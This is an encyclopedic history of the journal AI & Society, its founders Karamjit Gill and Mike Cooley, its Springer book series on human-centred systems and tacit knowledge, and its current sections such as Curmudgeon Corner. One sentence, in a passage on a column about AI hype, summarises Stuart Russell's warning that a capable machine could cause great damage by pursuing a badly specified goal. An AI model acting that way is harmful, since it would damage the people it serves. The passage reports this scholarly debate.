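# Karamjit S. Gill's influence through the journal AI &amp; Society and its Springer book series

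## How Gill and Mike Cooley founded the journal, 1981 to 1987

*AI & Society* is a peer-reviewed journal, published by Springer, about how artificial intelligence and related technologies affect working life, culture and politics. Karamjit S. Gill, now professor emeritus at the University of Brighton, planned it in the mid-1980s with Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist. Gill became its editor, and Cooley chaired its board for the next thirty years. The journal's *Guidelines for Special Issue Proposals* still lists Gill as editor-in-chief and gives his address. The *AI & Society* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article made in March 2026, also names him as editor-in-chief. Encyclopedia entries can lag behind a change of editor, so the entry is fair evidence that he held the post in early 2026 and weaker evidence for the end of the year.

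Most of the founding story comes from Gill. *Architect or Bee?* (Gill, 2016), an editorial marking Cooley's retirement from the chair, gives the fullest account, but it is written as a tribute to an old ally in frail health. Library records and the early issues confirm some of its names and dates. Gill is the only source for the American meetings and the dealings with publishers.

### The ideas the founders shared

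Gill first came across Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?* at a summer school at the University of Sussex in 1981. The title alludes to Karl Marx's remark that even a bad architect differs from the best of bees, because the architect pictures the building before putting it up. Cooley feared that computers were taking this kind of planning away from workers and leaving them only to carry out the plans. In *Human Centred Systems*, published in the journal's first volume, Cooley (1987) argued that methods from engineering and manufacturing tend to become the model for systems design everywhere, and that the loss of skill they had caused on the shop floor was therefore spreading to intellectual work, including the work of designers.

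Cooley had seen this from inside Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer. In 1976 shop stewards there, facing job losses, published an alternative plan for the company, the Lucas Plan. It proposed products that the workforce already had the skills to make, such as kidney machines and heat pumps, to end the company's dependence on military orders. Management rejected it. Gill calls Cooley the plan's architect, though stewards from many sites worked on it together. Cooley became one of its best-known advocates, and his complaints set the tone for the journal. He thought society got far less from its technology than it could have and wasted the ingenuity of ordinary people. He also regarded it as a myth that automation would by itself free them for creative work. The movement around him and the plan took the name "socially useful technology", meaning engineering skill directed to social needs.

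Tacit knowledge is know-how that people show in practice but cannot fully put into rules or words. For example, an experienced turner cutting metal parts on a lathe hears the pitch change as the tool begins to wear, and slows the cut before the surface spoils. There may be no rule for doing this, or none that would help a beginner.

If the firm brings in a computer, it could have a programmer in an office write out every cut, leaving the turner to load metal and press a button. Or the turner could decide at the machine how to make the part, while the computer works out the tool's path and repeats the job. Gill and Cooley wanted the turner to keep the decisions. They used the term "human-machine symbiosis" for this kind of partnership, in which people make the judgements and machines do the calculations. Their broader term, "human-centred systems", referred to technology designed to support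 and extend human skill and judgement instead of replacing them.

Gill says he believes the arrangement leads to much higher productivity and richer expertise, but the 2016 editorial includes no figures to support this.

The contrast between judgement and calculation owes much to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, and was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some decisions should not be left to computers, however capable they become, because judgement draws on having lived a human life. Cooley applied the contrast to the workshop, warning that turning people's knowledge and experience into data reduces their judgement to calculation and makes the worker an appendage of the machine.

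In the 1980s this argument was about expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, which were then the main commercial hope of AI. *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, a 2025 editorial in the journal about a member of its founding team, recalls that the builders of expert systems assumed a single exact language could hold what experts know, so that nobody would need the experts in person. If much of a specialist's skill is tacit, the rules will leave it out. The objection has less force against programs that learn from examples, since nobody has to state the rules for them. Cooley's other worry, about who keeps the skill and who gives the orders, does not depend on how the program works.

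Gill joined this British tradition to three others. The German tradition was called the humanisation of work and technology. Scandinavian researchers worked with trade unions so that employees could help design the systems they would use. Gill calls this approach both democratic participation and the collective resource tradition. Gill took from Italy what the journal's editorials call, much more vaguely, a tradition of empathy. Gill also credits the Lucas Plan with acting as a catalyst for the German and Scandinavian movements. That is hard to accept as it stands, because West Germany's federal programme for humanising work began in 1974 and Norwegian metalworkers were running their own computing project even earlier. The movements developed in parallel and later came into contact, partly through people whom Gill and Cooley brought together.

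### From children's theatre to a conference

Gill's practical work began in 1981 with the Computer Aided Animated Arts Theatre (CAAAT) at what was then Brighton Polytechnic. The project designed interactive tools for children with learning difficulties, drawing on animation, speech, robotics, performance, and research into language and visual literacy. Gill learned from it to start from a purpose and then design the machine. The founders did not oppose computers, since they were building things with them.

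The SEAKE Centre, which Gill also directed, grew out of CAAAT. SEAKE stands for Social and Educational Applications of Knowledge Engineering, and knowledge engineering means putting what experts know into a computer program. The centre ran annual workshops and conferences called Artificial Intelligence for Society. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett chaired the first. By Gill's account, people there suggested a humanistic forum on AI as an alternative to treating the mind as a computer.

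Several participants later joined the journal's boards, including Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science at Sussex; Alan Bundy, who worked on automated reasoning at Edinburgh; the Italian sociologists Massimo Negrotti and Achille Ardigò; and Ennals, who was then at Imperial College and in the Alvey Directorate, which ran the British government's programme for advanced computing. In 1986 Wiley published a volume of proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence for Society*, edited by Gill.

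The sources give different years for the conference. Gill dates the first one to 1983 and says the Wiley book came from it. *A tribute to Richard Ennals* mentions a conference of that name in 1985 and links it with a paper by Ennals in the same book. The series was annual, so there could easily have been meetings in both years, but it is unclear which one produced the book.

Ennals's paper proposed a "Strategic Health Initiative", a plan to apply advanced computing to health care. The name seems to be a reply to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme announced by Ronald Reagan in March 1983. Ennals published a book on that programme, *Star Wars*, in the same year as the Wiley volume. For this chapter at least, 1985 therefore seems the likelier origin. But the tribute is probably not an independent source. It introduces articles from the February 2025 issue, and dblp,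 a bibliography of computer science, lists an editorial by Gill at the head of that issue, so both dates may well come from Gill.

### The year in London and the visit to MIT

In 1985–86 Gill took a sabbatical at the Greater London Enterprise Board (GLEB), a development agency of the city's Labour administration. Cooley ran its technology side, where he had set up Technology Networks, which brought universities, trade unions and community organisations together to develop products. The networks closely resembled the Lucas Plan, but had the support of a city government.

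The year mattered to Gill mainly because Cooley introduced him to Peter Brödner and Felix Rauner from Germany, Lauge Rasmussen from Denmark, the British researchers Howard Rosenbrock (a control engineer) and Martin Corbett, and John Palmer, a journalist at *The Guardian*. All six joined the journal's founding boards.

Cooley then sponsored a research trip to the United States and put Gill in touch with Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum referred him to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both leading figures in AI at MIT; Hubert Dreyfus, the Berkeley philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*; David Noble, a historian of automation; Terry Winograd of Stanford; and Robert Lawler. Boden introduced Gill to Daniel Dennett, a philosopher much more sympathetic than Dreyfus to the idea of a thinking machine.

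Lawler organised a seminar for Gill at the MIT Media Lab, where, Gill writes, the plan took shape for an international journal called *Knowledge and Society*. Gill reports that both Weizenbaum and Minsky supported basing it in Europe, although Minsky was among the field's most confident champions and Weizenbaum among its severest critics. Lawler later wrote for the journal, and his article is the first listed in dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 3, 1989*. This supports the connection with Lawler but is not evidence of what Minsky said, though supporting a European journal would not have been a great concession for Minsky.

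Minsky's encouragement is more certain than his place on the boards. Gill names the people from the American trip and says they all became founding members, which would include Minsky and Papert. Another of Gill's lists of founders includes Weizenbaum, Dreyfus, Winograd and Dennett but omits Minsky and Papert, though it may be only a selection.

Even without Minsky, the boards included both people who thought AI rested on a philosophical mistake and people who had given their careers to it. Bundy built reasoning programs, while Dreyfus doubted that rules could capture intelligence at all. The engineers and work researchers from Cooley's circle cared less about whether machines could think than about who would control machines such as the lathe. Gill seems to have recruited through personal introductions and invited people from opposing sides. His choice to approach Bundy and Dennett suggests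 that he did not want a journal of one school.

The board members may also have been chosen for a more practical reason, since a new journal needs famous names to attract authors and a publisher. Board members often do little beyond lending their names, but some of these people also wrote for the journal. dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 2, 1988* lists an article by Dreyfus and another by Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett on human-centred manufacturing systems. In 1989 Brödner published a piece on the "computer-aided craftsman", a term that could describe the turner at the lathe.

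### Springer, the title and two launch dates

Back in London, Gill put the plan to Cooley, who agreed to back it if the journal kept to the human-centred approach. They tried a number of publishers, and only Springer responded well. Gill says luck played a part, because Jamie Cameron, who had been at Wiley when it published Gill's conference volume, had since moved to Springer to set up its London office. Cameron liked the idea of opening with a new international journal on technology and society. Cooley's 1987 article carries the imprint Springer-Verlag London, which is consistent with Gill's account of the London office.

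Gill says that Cameron suggested the title *AI & Society* in place of *Knowledge and Society*, and accepted Cooley's wish for a subtitle about human-centred systems (the subtitle later changed more than once). Gill has since read the title as an answer both to the exaggerated claims of AI's "high priests" and to politicians who said that there was no such thing as society. If he means Margaret Thatcher, the second part must be hindsight, because her remark dates from the autumn of 1987, when the journal was already in print.

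The journal began in 1986 or 1987, depending on whether one counts its launch or its first printed issue. Gill writes that Springer launched it in July 1986, and the journal's description of itself on Paperity's *AI & SOCIETY* page also reads "established in 1986". The library catalogue Finna lists the first printed issue, volume 1, number 1, as July to September 1987. A university record for Ennals (1987), *Socially useful artificial intelligence*, which appeared on pages 5 to 15 of that issue, also gives July 1987. The second volume opened in January 1988, which is consistent with a quarterly that started the previous summer. A biography of Cooley reposted on the blog of Lowry (2020) also dates his founding chairmanship to 1987, though a repost is weak evidence.

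There is therefore strong evidence from outside Gill's circle that the first issue appeared in July 1987. July 1986 is probably when the founders reached an agreement with Springer or when the boards were formed, which would fit the end of Gill's year at GLEB. But no dated document from 1986 supports this reading, and Gill's word "launched" does not quite match it.

Ennals's title applied the vocabulary of the Lucas Plan to AI. Around the same time, the founders started an AI For Society Club, which *A tribute to Richard Ennals* describes as a way for groups of people to apply the new techniques to social problems. The North American launch took place in Seattle in 1987, at a meeting of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group critical of the military's reliance on computers. Winograd chaired the meeting, and Doug Schuler, who helped with it, later joined the journal's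 advisory board.

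## The Springer book series and the research networks, 1988 to the late 1990s

Springer began publishing a companion book series within a year of the journal's first issue. Sixteen volumes had come out by 1996, on subjects from lathe software to the theatre. In his 2016 editorial *Transformative engagement*, Gill writes that he edited the series and that it brought in authors and readers from the arts, theatre and language. The catalogue records name the editors of each volume but no series editor, so his claim to have edited the series rests on his word. It is easy to believe, since the series soon took the journal's name and many of its authors sat on the journal's boards.

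### One series under three names

Two Swedish researchers, Bo Göranzon and Ingela Josefson, edited the first volume, *Knowledge, Skill and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). Springer still lists their introduction under a series called Foundations and Applications of Artificial Intelligence. In 1989 Springer described Rosenbrock's *Designing human-centred technology* as the second book in the series Artificial Intelligence and Society, so it had evidently renamed the series and counted the 1988 volume as the first.

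A library catalogue at Texas A&M University lists *Crossing the Border* (Corbett, Rasmussen and Rauner, 1991) and *Skill and Education* (Göranzon and Florin, 1992) under versions of the second name, but lists Gill's *Human Machine Symbiosis* (1996) under the third, Human-centred Systems. Springer now also uses the third name, with ISSN 1431-0856, for older volumes such as Göranzon and Florin's *Artificial Intelligence, Culture and Language* (1990).

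Göranzon's *The Practical Intellect* (1992) is misleadingly described as "fifth in the series", although at least eight volumes had come out before that year. That number is based only on the four earlier books that Göranzon had co-edited, all linked to a conference in Stockholm.

The table lists the thirteen volumes with confirmed titles. The years come from Springer, library records, reviews and the Swedish bookseller Bokus, and these sources sometimes differ by a year.

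| Year | Title | Author or editors |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | *Knowledge, Skill and Artificial Intelligence* | Göranzon and Josefson |
| 1989 | *Designing Human-centred Technology* | Rosenbrock |
| 1990 | *Artificial Intelligence, Culture and Language* | Göranzon and Florin |
| 1991 | *Artificial Intelligence and Human Institutions* | Richard Ennals |
| 1991 | *Crossing the Border* | Corbett and colleagues |
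| 1991 | *Dialogue and Technology* | Göranzon and Florin |
| 1991 | *Understanding the Artificial* | Massimo Negrotti |
| 1992 | *Connectionism in Context* | Andy Clark and Rudi Lutz |
| 1992 | *Human Centred Systems in the Global Economy* | Yuji Masuda |
| 1992 | *Skill and Education* | Göranzon and Florin |
| 1992 | *The Practical Intellect* | Göranzon |
| 1994 | *Skill, Technology and Enlightenment* | Göranzon |
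| 1996 | *Human Machine Symbiosis* | Gill |

Bokus lists three more. One is a study of women's jobs in the clothing industry in four European Community countries. Another, from 1990, has an introductory text by Cooley and is almost certainly Brödner's *The Shape of Future Technology*. The third, from 1996, is probably *Information Society*, which Gill edited, but only its date and subject support the match.

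Some of these books had little to do with factories. Negrotti's contributors thought the debate about AI had focused too much on the word "intelligence" and neglected "artificial". They wanted researchers to study machines as things of their own kind instead of measuring them against people. The series also extended beyond expert systems. *Connectionism in Context* collected nine essays on connectionist models, which are networks that learn from examples.

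### The Manchester lathe

Rosenbrock had held the chair of control engineering at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST) since 1966. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's biographical profile *Howard Rosenbrock*, he became convinced early on that computers could improve the nature of work as well as the efficiency of manufacturing. From about 1968 he and his colleagues wrote software for designing control systems, with a graphic display that designers could use interactively instead of pencil, paper and slide rule. The lathe project extended the idea to the shop floor, aiming for a manufacturing system in which the operators would not be subordinate to the machines.

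The engineers wanted to counter Taylorism, which is named after the American engineer Frederick Taylor and gives all the planning to managers and specialists, leaving workers to follow instructions. Numerical control, which runs a machine tool from a written program, fitted this pattern well if the program came from an office. In an older alternative called record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements for later repetition. Rosenbrock discusses both methods in the 1989 book. The UMIST team developed software for a computer-controlled lathe that left the programming to the machine's operator.

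The book is unusually open about how the work went. A psychologist, engineers, a computer scientist and a works director each give an account, and another chapter assesses the project from Scandinavia. Rosenbrock also reprinted the funding application and part of the transcript of a July 1982 steering committee meeting.

Two of the chapters cover the "blank table debate", a disagreement about the software among people who agreed on supporting the operator's skill. The psychologist treats it as a case of negotiating a design, while the chapter on the cutting software calls it "a divergence of opinion". The table was probably a list of cutting conditions on the operator's screen, and the question was whether the computer should fill it in first. If it did, the turner would start with a sensible speed and depth of cut and could change them, but after a few months might accept whatever came up.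 If the table started blank, the turner would have to keep making the judgement, and the firm would lose some of the benefit of having a computer. This account is inferred from the chapters' headings, which do not show who took which side.

### From one lathe to three factories

The next project was much larger. Project 1217 of ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology, dealt with computer-integrated manufacturing, which links design, planning and machining through one computer system. *The ESPRIT Project* (Murphy, 1989), a chapter of Rosenbrock's book, describes the project at the start of its third and final year. The coordinator was Greater London Enterprise, the successor to the board where Gill had spent his sabbatical with Cooley.

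The team needed a way to judge whether a workplace was human-centred. *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work* (Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett, 1988), published in the journal, proposed six dimensions, each with six levels: time, freedom of movement, social relations, responsibility, qualification and control over stress. At level five, a central department plans everything and the worker stays in one place, keeping to the machine's rhythm. At level zero, largely autonomous groups plan production and organise their own time.

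Engineers found it hard to picture a machine that would meet criteria like these, so the researchers rewrote the criteria as scenarios describing the conditions of a working day at different levels. They also wanted future users to be on the design team for several years.

Rauner and colleagues acknowledged that human-centredness was "ultimately a subjective concept" and that the users of a system often have conflicting interests. Workers who try out a machine in a laboratory do not face the pay system or the pressure of a real factory, and may behave differently because researchers are watching. Engineers must also decide what a machine should do before they build it, but nobody can tell whether it is humane until it exists. In response, the article proposed continued discussion between designers and users, which is sensible but leaves open who decides when they disagree.

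The project produced working systems. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists three demonstrations. Rolls-Royce had a turning cell at its Leavesden plant, the cable company BICC set up a small cell making electrical connectors near Portsmouth, and a site at the University of Bremen tested software for scheduling work on the shop floor. The team also built a sketching tool that let people draw a part by hand, discuss it and send the result to a computer-aided design system. Otherwise, the team used existing software where possible, running on personal computers connected by a factory network.

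According to the enthusiastic summary in CORDIS, the demonstrations proved the approach flexible and robust, but the summary includes no measurements of output, cost or skill, and no comparison with a conventionally automated plant. Six of the participating organisations expected to sell products or services based on the work during 1990. *Crossing the Border* used the project as a case study in how users, managers, engineers and social scientists could design such a system together, and offered guidelines for others who wanted to try.

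### Stockholm and the books on tacit knowledge

Göranzon and Josefson came to the journal through its interest in tacit knowledge. Gill recalls that the journal and the 1986 Wiley book prompted them to visit Brighton while they were planning a conference on culture, language and artificial intelligence. The Swedish Centre for Working Life held the conference in Stockholm in May and June 1988. Göranzon reports more than 300 participants from over fifteen countries, while the publisher of the 1990 volume gives a figure of over 360 in its description of the book. Cooley, Dreyfus, Ennals, Negrotti and Gill attended.

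The centre had concluded from its research that mathematical and engineering models could not by themselves explain what computers do to people's knowledge. Göranzon and Josefson had already set out this problem in their introduction to the 1988 volume, where they compared two Japanese forecasts. The first, from 1972, predicted that education would create a "computer mind" by 1985. The second, from 1985, included an example of how prolonged computer use affected people's confidence in their own actions.

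Springer published that volume on 30 May 1988, so it can hardly be a record of the conference, although Göranzon links it to the event. The 1990, 1991 and 1992 collections are closer to a record, since the editors drew their contributors from people who attended and researchers doing related work.

One argument in this circle came from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. To use a written rule, a person has to know when and how it applies. A second rule could explain that, but the person would then have to know how to apply the second rule. At some point people must simply know how to go on, and they learn this through examples and correction from skilled people. The argument implies that even a very complete set of rules would need skilled people to use it, which goes further than the complaint that expert systems left things out. The Norwegian philosopher Kjell Johannessen wrote about rule-following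 and tacit knowledge in the journal in 1988, and Allan Janik took up the subject in the 1990 conference volume.

The Swedish books tied such philosophy to case studies of occupations. In *The Practical Intellect*, for example, Göranzon examined what happened when computers entered forest rangers' work, and the conflict between calculation and the rangers' judgement.

The Dialogue Seminar, which met at the Royal Dramatic Theatre in Stockholm throughout the conference, brought in the theatre. Several participants wrote for *Dialogue and Technology*, which is therefore more philosophical and artistic than the engineering volumes. This supports Gill's claim that the series widened the journal's circle to the arts, at least among authors. There are no sales or subscription figures to show whether the readership widened too. Another Stockholm conference, in 1993, led to *Skill, Technology and Enlightenment*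 and was part of an effort to create an international graduate programme on culture, skill and technology.

### Japan, India and a club without funds

The Japanese connection began with a symposium that Gill's SEAKE Centre organised in 1989. Cooley chaired it, and Yuji Masuda and Fumihiko Satofuka led a delegation sponsored by Japan's foreign ministry. Gill writes that the meeting led European and Japanese researchers to collaborate under FAST, the European Commission's forecasting programme, and that Masuda and Satofuka both joined the journal's boards.

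Masuda's 1992 volume is firmer evidence that the network was active. It contains the proceedings of a workshop at Tokyo Keizai University, with contributors from Europe, Japan, the United States, South East Asia, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Gill wrote one of the chapters. The European projects had been about who should program the lathe, but the Tokyo workshop dealt with industrial culture, international economies and how knowledge moves between countries.

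In the later 1990s Gill coordinated an EU–India network on cross-cultural innovation, and Cooley chaired its steering committee at the European Commission's invitation. Ashok Jain and Partha Banerjee, from the Indian side, and Dietrich Brandt of Aachen joined the journal's boards. In *Transformative engagement* Gill credits the network with starting the journal's debate on knowledge, culture and communication, which became its main theme after 2000. Only Gill gives this account, but it fits the change of subject already visible in Masuda's book.

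The AI For Society Club, which dates from the British Computer Society's 1987 expert systems conference, was more modest. In *Book Reviews* (*The Knowledge Engineering Review*, 1991), Ennals admits that practical demonstrations were harder to develop than expected and that some people withdrew from the unfunded work. The networks that lasted had public funding. Gill and Ennals both published accounts of the club, but there is little sign that it brought the journal many new authors.

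### Gill's own volume

*Human Machine Symbiosis* brought these strands together in 480 pages. It opens with a long chapter by Gill, "The Foundations of Human-centred Systems", which starts from the problems of the 1990s: environmental risk, social vulnerability, brittle economic and political orthodoxies, and growing dependence on technical systems. Gill traces these problems to a mechanistic approach to science and technology, which he breaks down into three beliefs. The first is Taylor's belief that every task has a single best method. The second, which he calls the "sameness of science", seems to mean that valid knowledge must take the same form everywhere. The third is the dream of an exact language, free of the ambiguity of ordinary speech.

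Gill proposes bringing back what these beliefs exclude. He argues that designers should start from human purposes, involve the people who will use a system, and allow for tacit knowledge and cultural differences. Symbiosis between people and machines is one part of this programme. The chapter draws on a wide literature, from Wittgenstein and the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire to research on how groups use computers together (computer-supported cooperative work).

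Gill's diagnosis has an impressive range, but he tries to explain too much with it. Pollution and brittle economies have many causes, and firms may choose a deskilling machine because it saves wages, whatever their managers believe about science. Cooley's older argument about who gives the orders explains that choice better. Gill is more convincing when he describes how the British, Scandinavian and German movements converged in the European Commission's work on "anthropocentric systems", its term for much the same idea.

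### "Ignored as marginal"

Ennals's 1991 review of *Artificial Experts*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, also contains the best-known criticism of this literature. Ennals remarked in passing that the "unfamiliar style" of the work by Göranzon and colleagues had allowed others to ignore the case for human-centred systems as marginal. He was an ally, a founding member of the journal with a book of his own in the series. His criticism was of the Swedish books, and roughly half of the series had yet to appear.

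Ennals admired Collins for combining the philosophy with a practical example, an expert system that taught people to grow semiconductor crystals. Collins accepted that experts cannot state all they know, but he reached a conclusion programmers could use, that this mattered much less if the users were themselves experts who could supply what the rules left out.

Pritchard (1993), a medical adviser at a cancer research charity, raised a related objection to Ennals's own book in *Book reviews*. Pritchard found the book worthwhile but not easy to read, and thought it a series of vignettes rather than a coherent whole, but suggested that project leaders put the book's list of sixteen conditions for collaborative AI work on the wall.

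The European Commission funded project 1217, and in 1990 its FAST programme funded a major study of anthropocentric production. One purpose of the study, according to *FAST*, a page by the consultancy Cheshire Henbury, was to persuade ESPRIT to adopt the human-centred approach as Europe's own way of using computers in manufacturing. In *Anthropocentric Production Systems are Socio-Technological Innovations*, Wobbe, a Commission official, argued on economic grounds that customised, high-quality products required this kind of factory. *Human-centred design* (Moore, 1996), an article for the University of Toronto's magazine, brought the idea to general readers, quoting Gill and recommending the approach as an alternative to replacing staff with machines.

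*The Development of user-centered advanced manufacturing technology* (Corbett, 1996) surveyed makers of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, Germany and Japan. The manufacturers served different customers but had much the same, essentially technocentric, view of good design. Corbett had worked on the Manchester lathe and co-written *Crossing the Border*, and so had every reason to hope for a better result.

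The human-centred view gained ground in computing, but others received most of the credit. In *‘Human-centred’ computing*, a chapter from the early 2000s, Bannon describes this view moving from the edge of the field towards its centre. He names several Scandinavians, the German computer scientist Christiane Floyd, and Winograd among its pioneers, but not Gill, Cooley or Rosenbrock. Bannon knew *AI & Society*, having published in it in 1990.

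Ennals was therefore right about the neglect, at least outside Brussels, but style can explain only part of it. Project 1217 had working demonstrations and large industrial partners, yet machine-tool makers carried on much as before. According to CORDIS, a harder obstacle was that a firm installing such a system for the first time had to make significant changes to its organisation, culture, training and finances. The lathe's manufacturer could not make those changes for the firm.

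## Curmudgeon Corner, Open Forum and special issues

The journal changed its subject over the same years as the book series. It began as a journal of human-centred systems and is now subtitled *Knowledge, Culture and Communication*. Gill described this change twice in 2016, putting the stages in a different order each time.

In *Architect or Bee?*, Gill describes a first decade devoted to human-centred systems, then a period on machine intelligence, then the present focus. In *Transformative engagement*, from earlier the same year, machine intelligence comes first, in the 1980s, and human-centred systems follow in the 1990s. Library records do not settle the order. A German library catalogue gives the journal's subtitle from 1987 as "the journal of human-centred systems and machine intelligence", while Loughborough University's library gives only "the journal of human centred systems" for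 a run starting with the same volume. Cataloguers do not always record when a subtitle changed, so neither record establishes when the journal used the subtitle it lists.

The two subjects probably overlapped from the start, since in its early years the journal criticised expert systems and proposed human-centred machines instead. *Transformative engagement* also describes the 1990s as a return to human-centred systems, prompted by European research programmes. Gill's accounts of the latest phase are consistent.

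The journal's current scope, which Paperity reproduces, covers ethics, philosophy, design and media arts, among other subjects. The editors still describe the journal as rooted in the human-centred tradition, and still want work on the tacit and on what nobody can model in advance. They have more recently added that they want society to shape algorithms instead of the reverse. They are also interested in a shift "from personalization to personification", which seems to mean a shift from software that adapts to its user to software that people treat as a person.

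### What goes where

The journal now has four parts, with book reviews forming a shorter category within Reviews.

| Section | Usual length in words | What the editors want | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10,000 | Theory, sound methods and strong evidence | Peer reviewers |
| Open Forum | 8,000 | Work on the social effects of emerging technologies and practices | Peer reviewers |
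| Reviews | 8,000 | Critical surveys of research, policy or practice | Peer reviewers |
| Book reviews | 1,000 to 1,500 | Critical assessment of a book | Editorial Board |
| Curmudgeon Corner | 1,000 to 1,500 | An opinion, forcefully argued | Editorial Board |

Open Forum authors must engage closely with earlier scholarship and treat controversial themes with balance. The section publishes most of the journal's articles. *AI & Society* lists 42 articles, excluding corrections, that went online between 25 July and 19 September 2024. Of these, 27 were in Open Forum, eight in Curmudgeon Corner and only five among the main research papers.

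*AI & Society*'s *Notes for Reviewers* invites papers that challenge orthodoxies, and still lists industrial cultures and working life among the journal's interests. Reviewers must also judge whether an author has tried the proposed method in a practical setting, a criterion that suits a study of a factory or hospital better than a philosophical essay. They can choose whether to sign their reports.

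The same notes describe a Student Forum for ongoing research, which could include case studies and "action research", in which researchers try to improve a situation while studying it. The forum seems to have ended, though the editors do not appear to have announced its closure. The journal's current scope omits it, and the latest paper labelled Student Forum in the 2024 list is Anna van Oosterzee's, on AI and mental health, dated 2 August 2024. The reviewers' notes may be out of date.

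### A column for the bad-tempered

Curmudgeon Corner was running by March 2016 and may be older, since no founding notice has been found. That month, Ennals (2016) published *Artificial stupidity*, which took its title from a set of sessions at the 1988 Stockholm conference and again criticized the Strategic Defense Initiative.

Sha Xin Wei, who works across philosophy and the media arts, runs the column. By September 2025, Marcus Foth, a professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), had joined him as an associate editor of the journal. In announcing the appointment, QUT especially encouraged women to contribute and assured them that nobody has to look like the stereotype of Einstein.

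Some of the rules have become tighter. *AI & Society*'s *Guidelines for contributors to the Curmudgeon Corner*, which predate the current scope, set a target of 1,000 words and a maximum of 2,000, and discouraged more than one or two references. They also called for passion, good information, an explanation of why the author cared, and no academic language. The limits are now 1,500 words, three references and two authors, and the editors recommend a "slightly combative or contrarian edge".

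*The web and its sorceries* (Longo, 2016) uses one idea from physics to object to the effects of computer networks. Longo grants that networks let people meet others who are distant and different, and compares this with the exchanges that enriched Greece and Renaissance Italy. But when a particle has very many neighbours, physicists can often replace their separate influences with a single average. Longo suggests that a network can similarly average out people's differences, so that nobody stands out.

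The comparison is memorable and explains how more contact could produce less variety. But it works best if everyone is exposed to much the same influences. People online also sort themselves into groups, which could become hostile to one another and converge on different averages instead of a single bland one. Longo's worry might then hold within each group but not across the whole network.

*The new AI spring* (Maclure 2020), a column that went online in 2019, offers what its subtitle calls "a deflationary view" of AI, one that tempers the larger claims. It cites several of the best-known arguments about very powerful AI. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves by a method that can be improved, its successors could become far more intelligent than people. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote about futures shaped by such machines. The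 computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a capable machine could do great damage by pursuing a goal its makers had specified badly.

A deflationary view has to answer these arguments separately. Maclure also cites Dreyfus, who was well known for doubting that computers can match human intelligence. Such doubts bear directly on Chalmers's first step, but Russell's warning requires only that a machine be good at reaching its goal, not that it be conscious or resemble a person. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2019, which weakens any deflationary case based on what machines could not yet do more than one based on how they work or who controls them.

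The column also has ten references, far more than either set of rules allows. The editors may have brought in the limits later or waived them.

By 2025 there were a great many short opinion pieces. dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 40* (2025) lists 13 in the January issue, alongside 16 full-length articles. dblp does not label the sections, but at least two of the short pieces in the March issue carry the Curmudgeon label in the journal's own 2024 list, so most of the others are probably columns too. Their titles include "Nationalize AI!" and a plea for AI that is averse to risk instead of aligned with human values. (Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a loss, which brings the values back.)

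One of the February pieces, by Quan-Hoang Vuong and Manh-Tung Ho, extends Longo's worry to language models. Gill summarises it in *A tribute to Richard Ennals*. Vuong and Ho argue that the meaning of a concept is hard to explain even to someone who speaks the same language, and that automatic translation may make people shallowly familiar with many concepts yet convinced that they understand them. They fear that this could colonise the minds of people who speak "weaker" languages.

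The point about false confidence is the best part, because researchers could test it by asking readers of machine translations to explain what they had read. The point about colonisation is more doubtful. A model trained mostly on English may well carry English assumptions into Vietnamese, but it can also give Vietnamese readers access to books that no publisher would have paid to translate. Which effect is larger probably depends on the language and the use, and two pages are too few to answer the question.

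### What the board can and cannot catch

Board review suits this kind of writing in some respects. An ordinary referee would ask for evidence, qualifications and a literature survey, none of which fits into 1,500 words with three references. Referees also tend to be hard on authors who think the field is mistaken, and the column exists partly for such authors.

Columns can also appear sooner than refereed papers. In August 2020, after a public outcry, the government abandoned the grades that an algorithm had given English school-leavers. Gill was already discussing Helen Smith's article on the affair, probably a column, in an editorial on 10 October. Full refereeing could easily have taken until the following summer. Smith argued that the grades would have widened the gap between private schools and disadvantaged pupils, and that AI researchers had a duty to speak out.

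The risk is that nobody with the right knowledge checks the facts. In another short piece from February 2025, Anthony Chambers and Nate Lewis compare generative AI with the California gold rush. According to Gill, they explain that the people who prospered were those who supplied the miners, and give Levi Strauss and his durable denim jeans as an example. Strauss did sell goods in San Francisco in the 1850s, but a historian would probably have noticed that he and his partner patented their riveted trousers only in 1873, long after the rush. The argument also has a gap, because the story suggests that companies should sell AI tools, while the advice to executives is to prepare carefully before using them. It is not obvious what is contrarian about this either.

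A board also risks repeatedly publishing people it knows. Ennals was already a founding member of the journal when the column published him, and Ho signed four of the short pieces in the first three issues of 2025. Neither fact shows favouritism, since prolific authors submit more work, but blind refereeing would give outsiders more assurance. Databases such as dblp also list the columns among refereed articles without labelling them, so readers there cannot tell that only the board reviewed them.

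### How a special issue comes about

Special issues give people outside the board more influence over the journal's subjects. Under *AI & Society*'s guidelines, proposals can come from conferences, workshops, board members or people they know, and the editors can also commission them. The guest editors send Gill a draft call for papers, a timetable, their CVs and an explanation of how the theme fits the journal. If Gill sees potential, he works with them on the proposal before making the final decision. Every special issue must have an open call, so guest editors cannot limit it to conference papers by their friends.

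Submissions then go through the journal's normal peer review, and an editor who has a competing interest in a manuscript must hand it to someone else. The guidelines have no similar rule for choosing themes, which depends a good deal on Gill's judgement.

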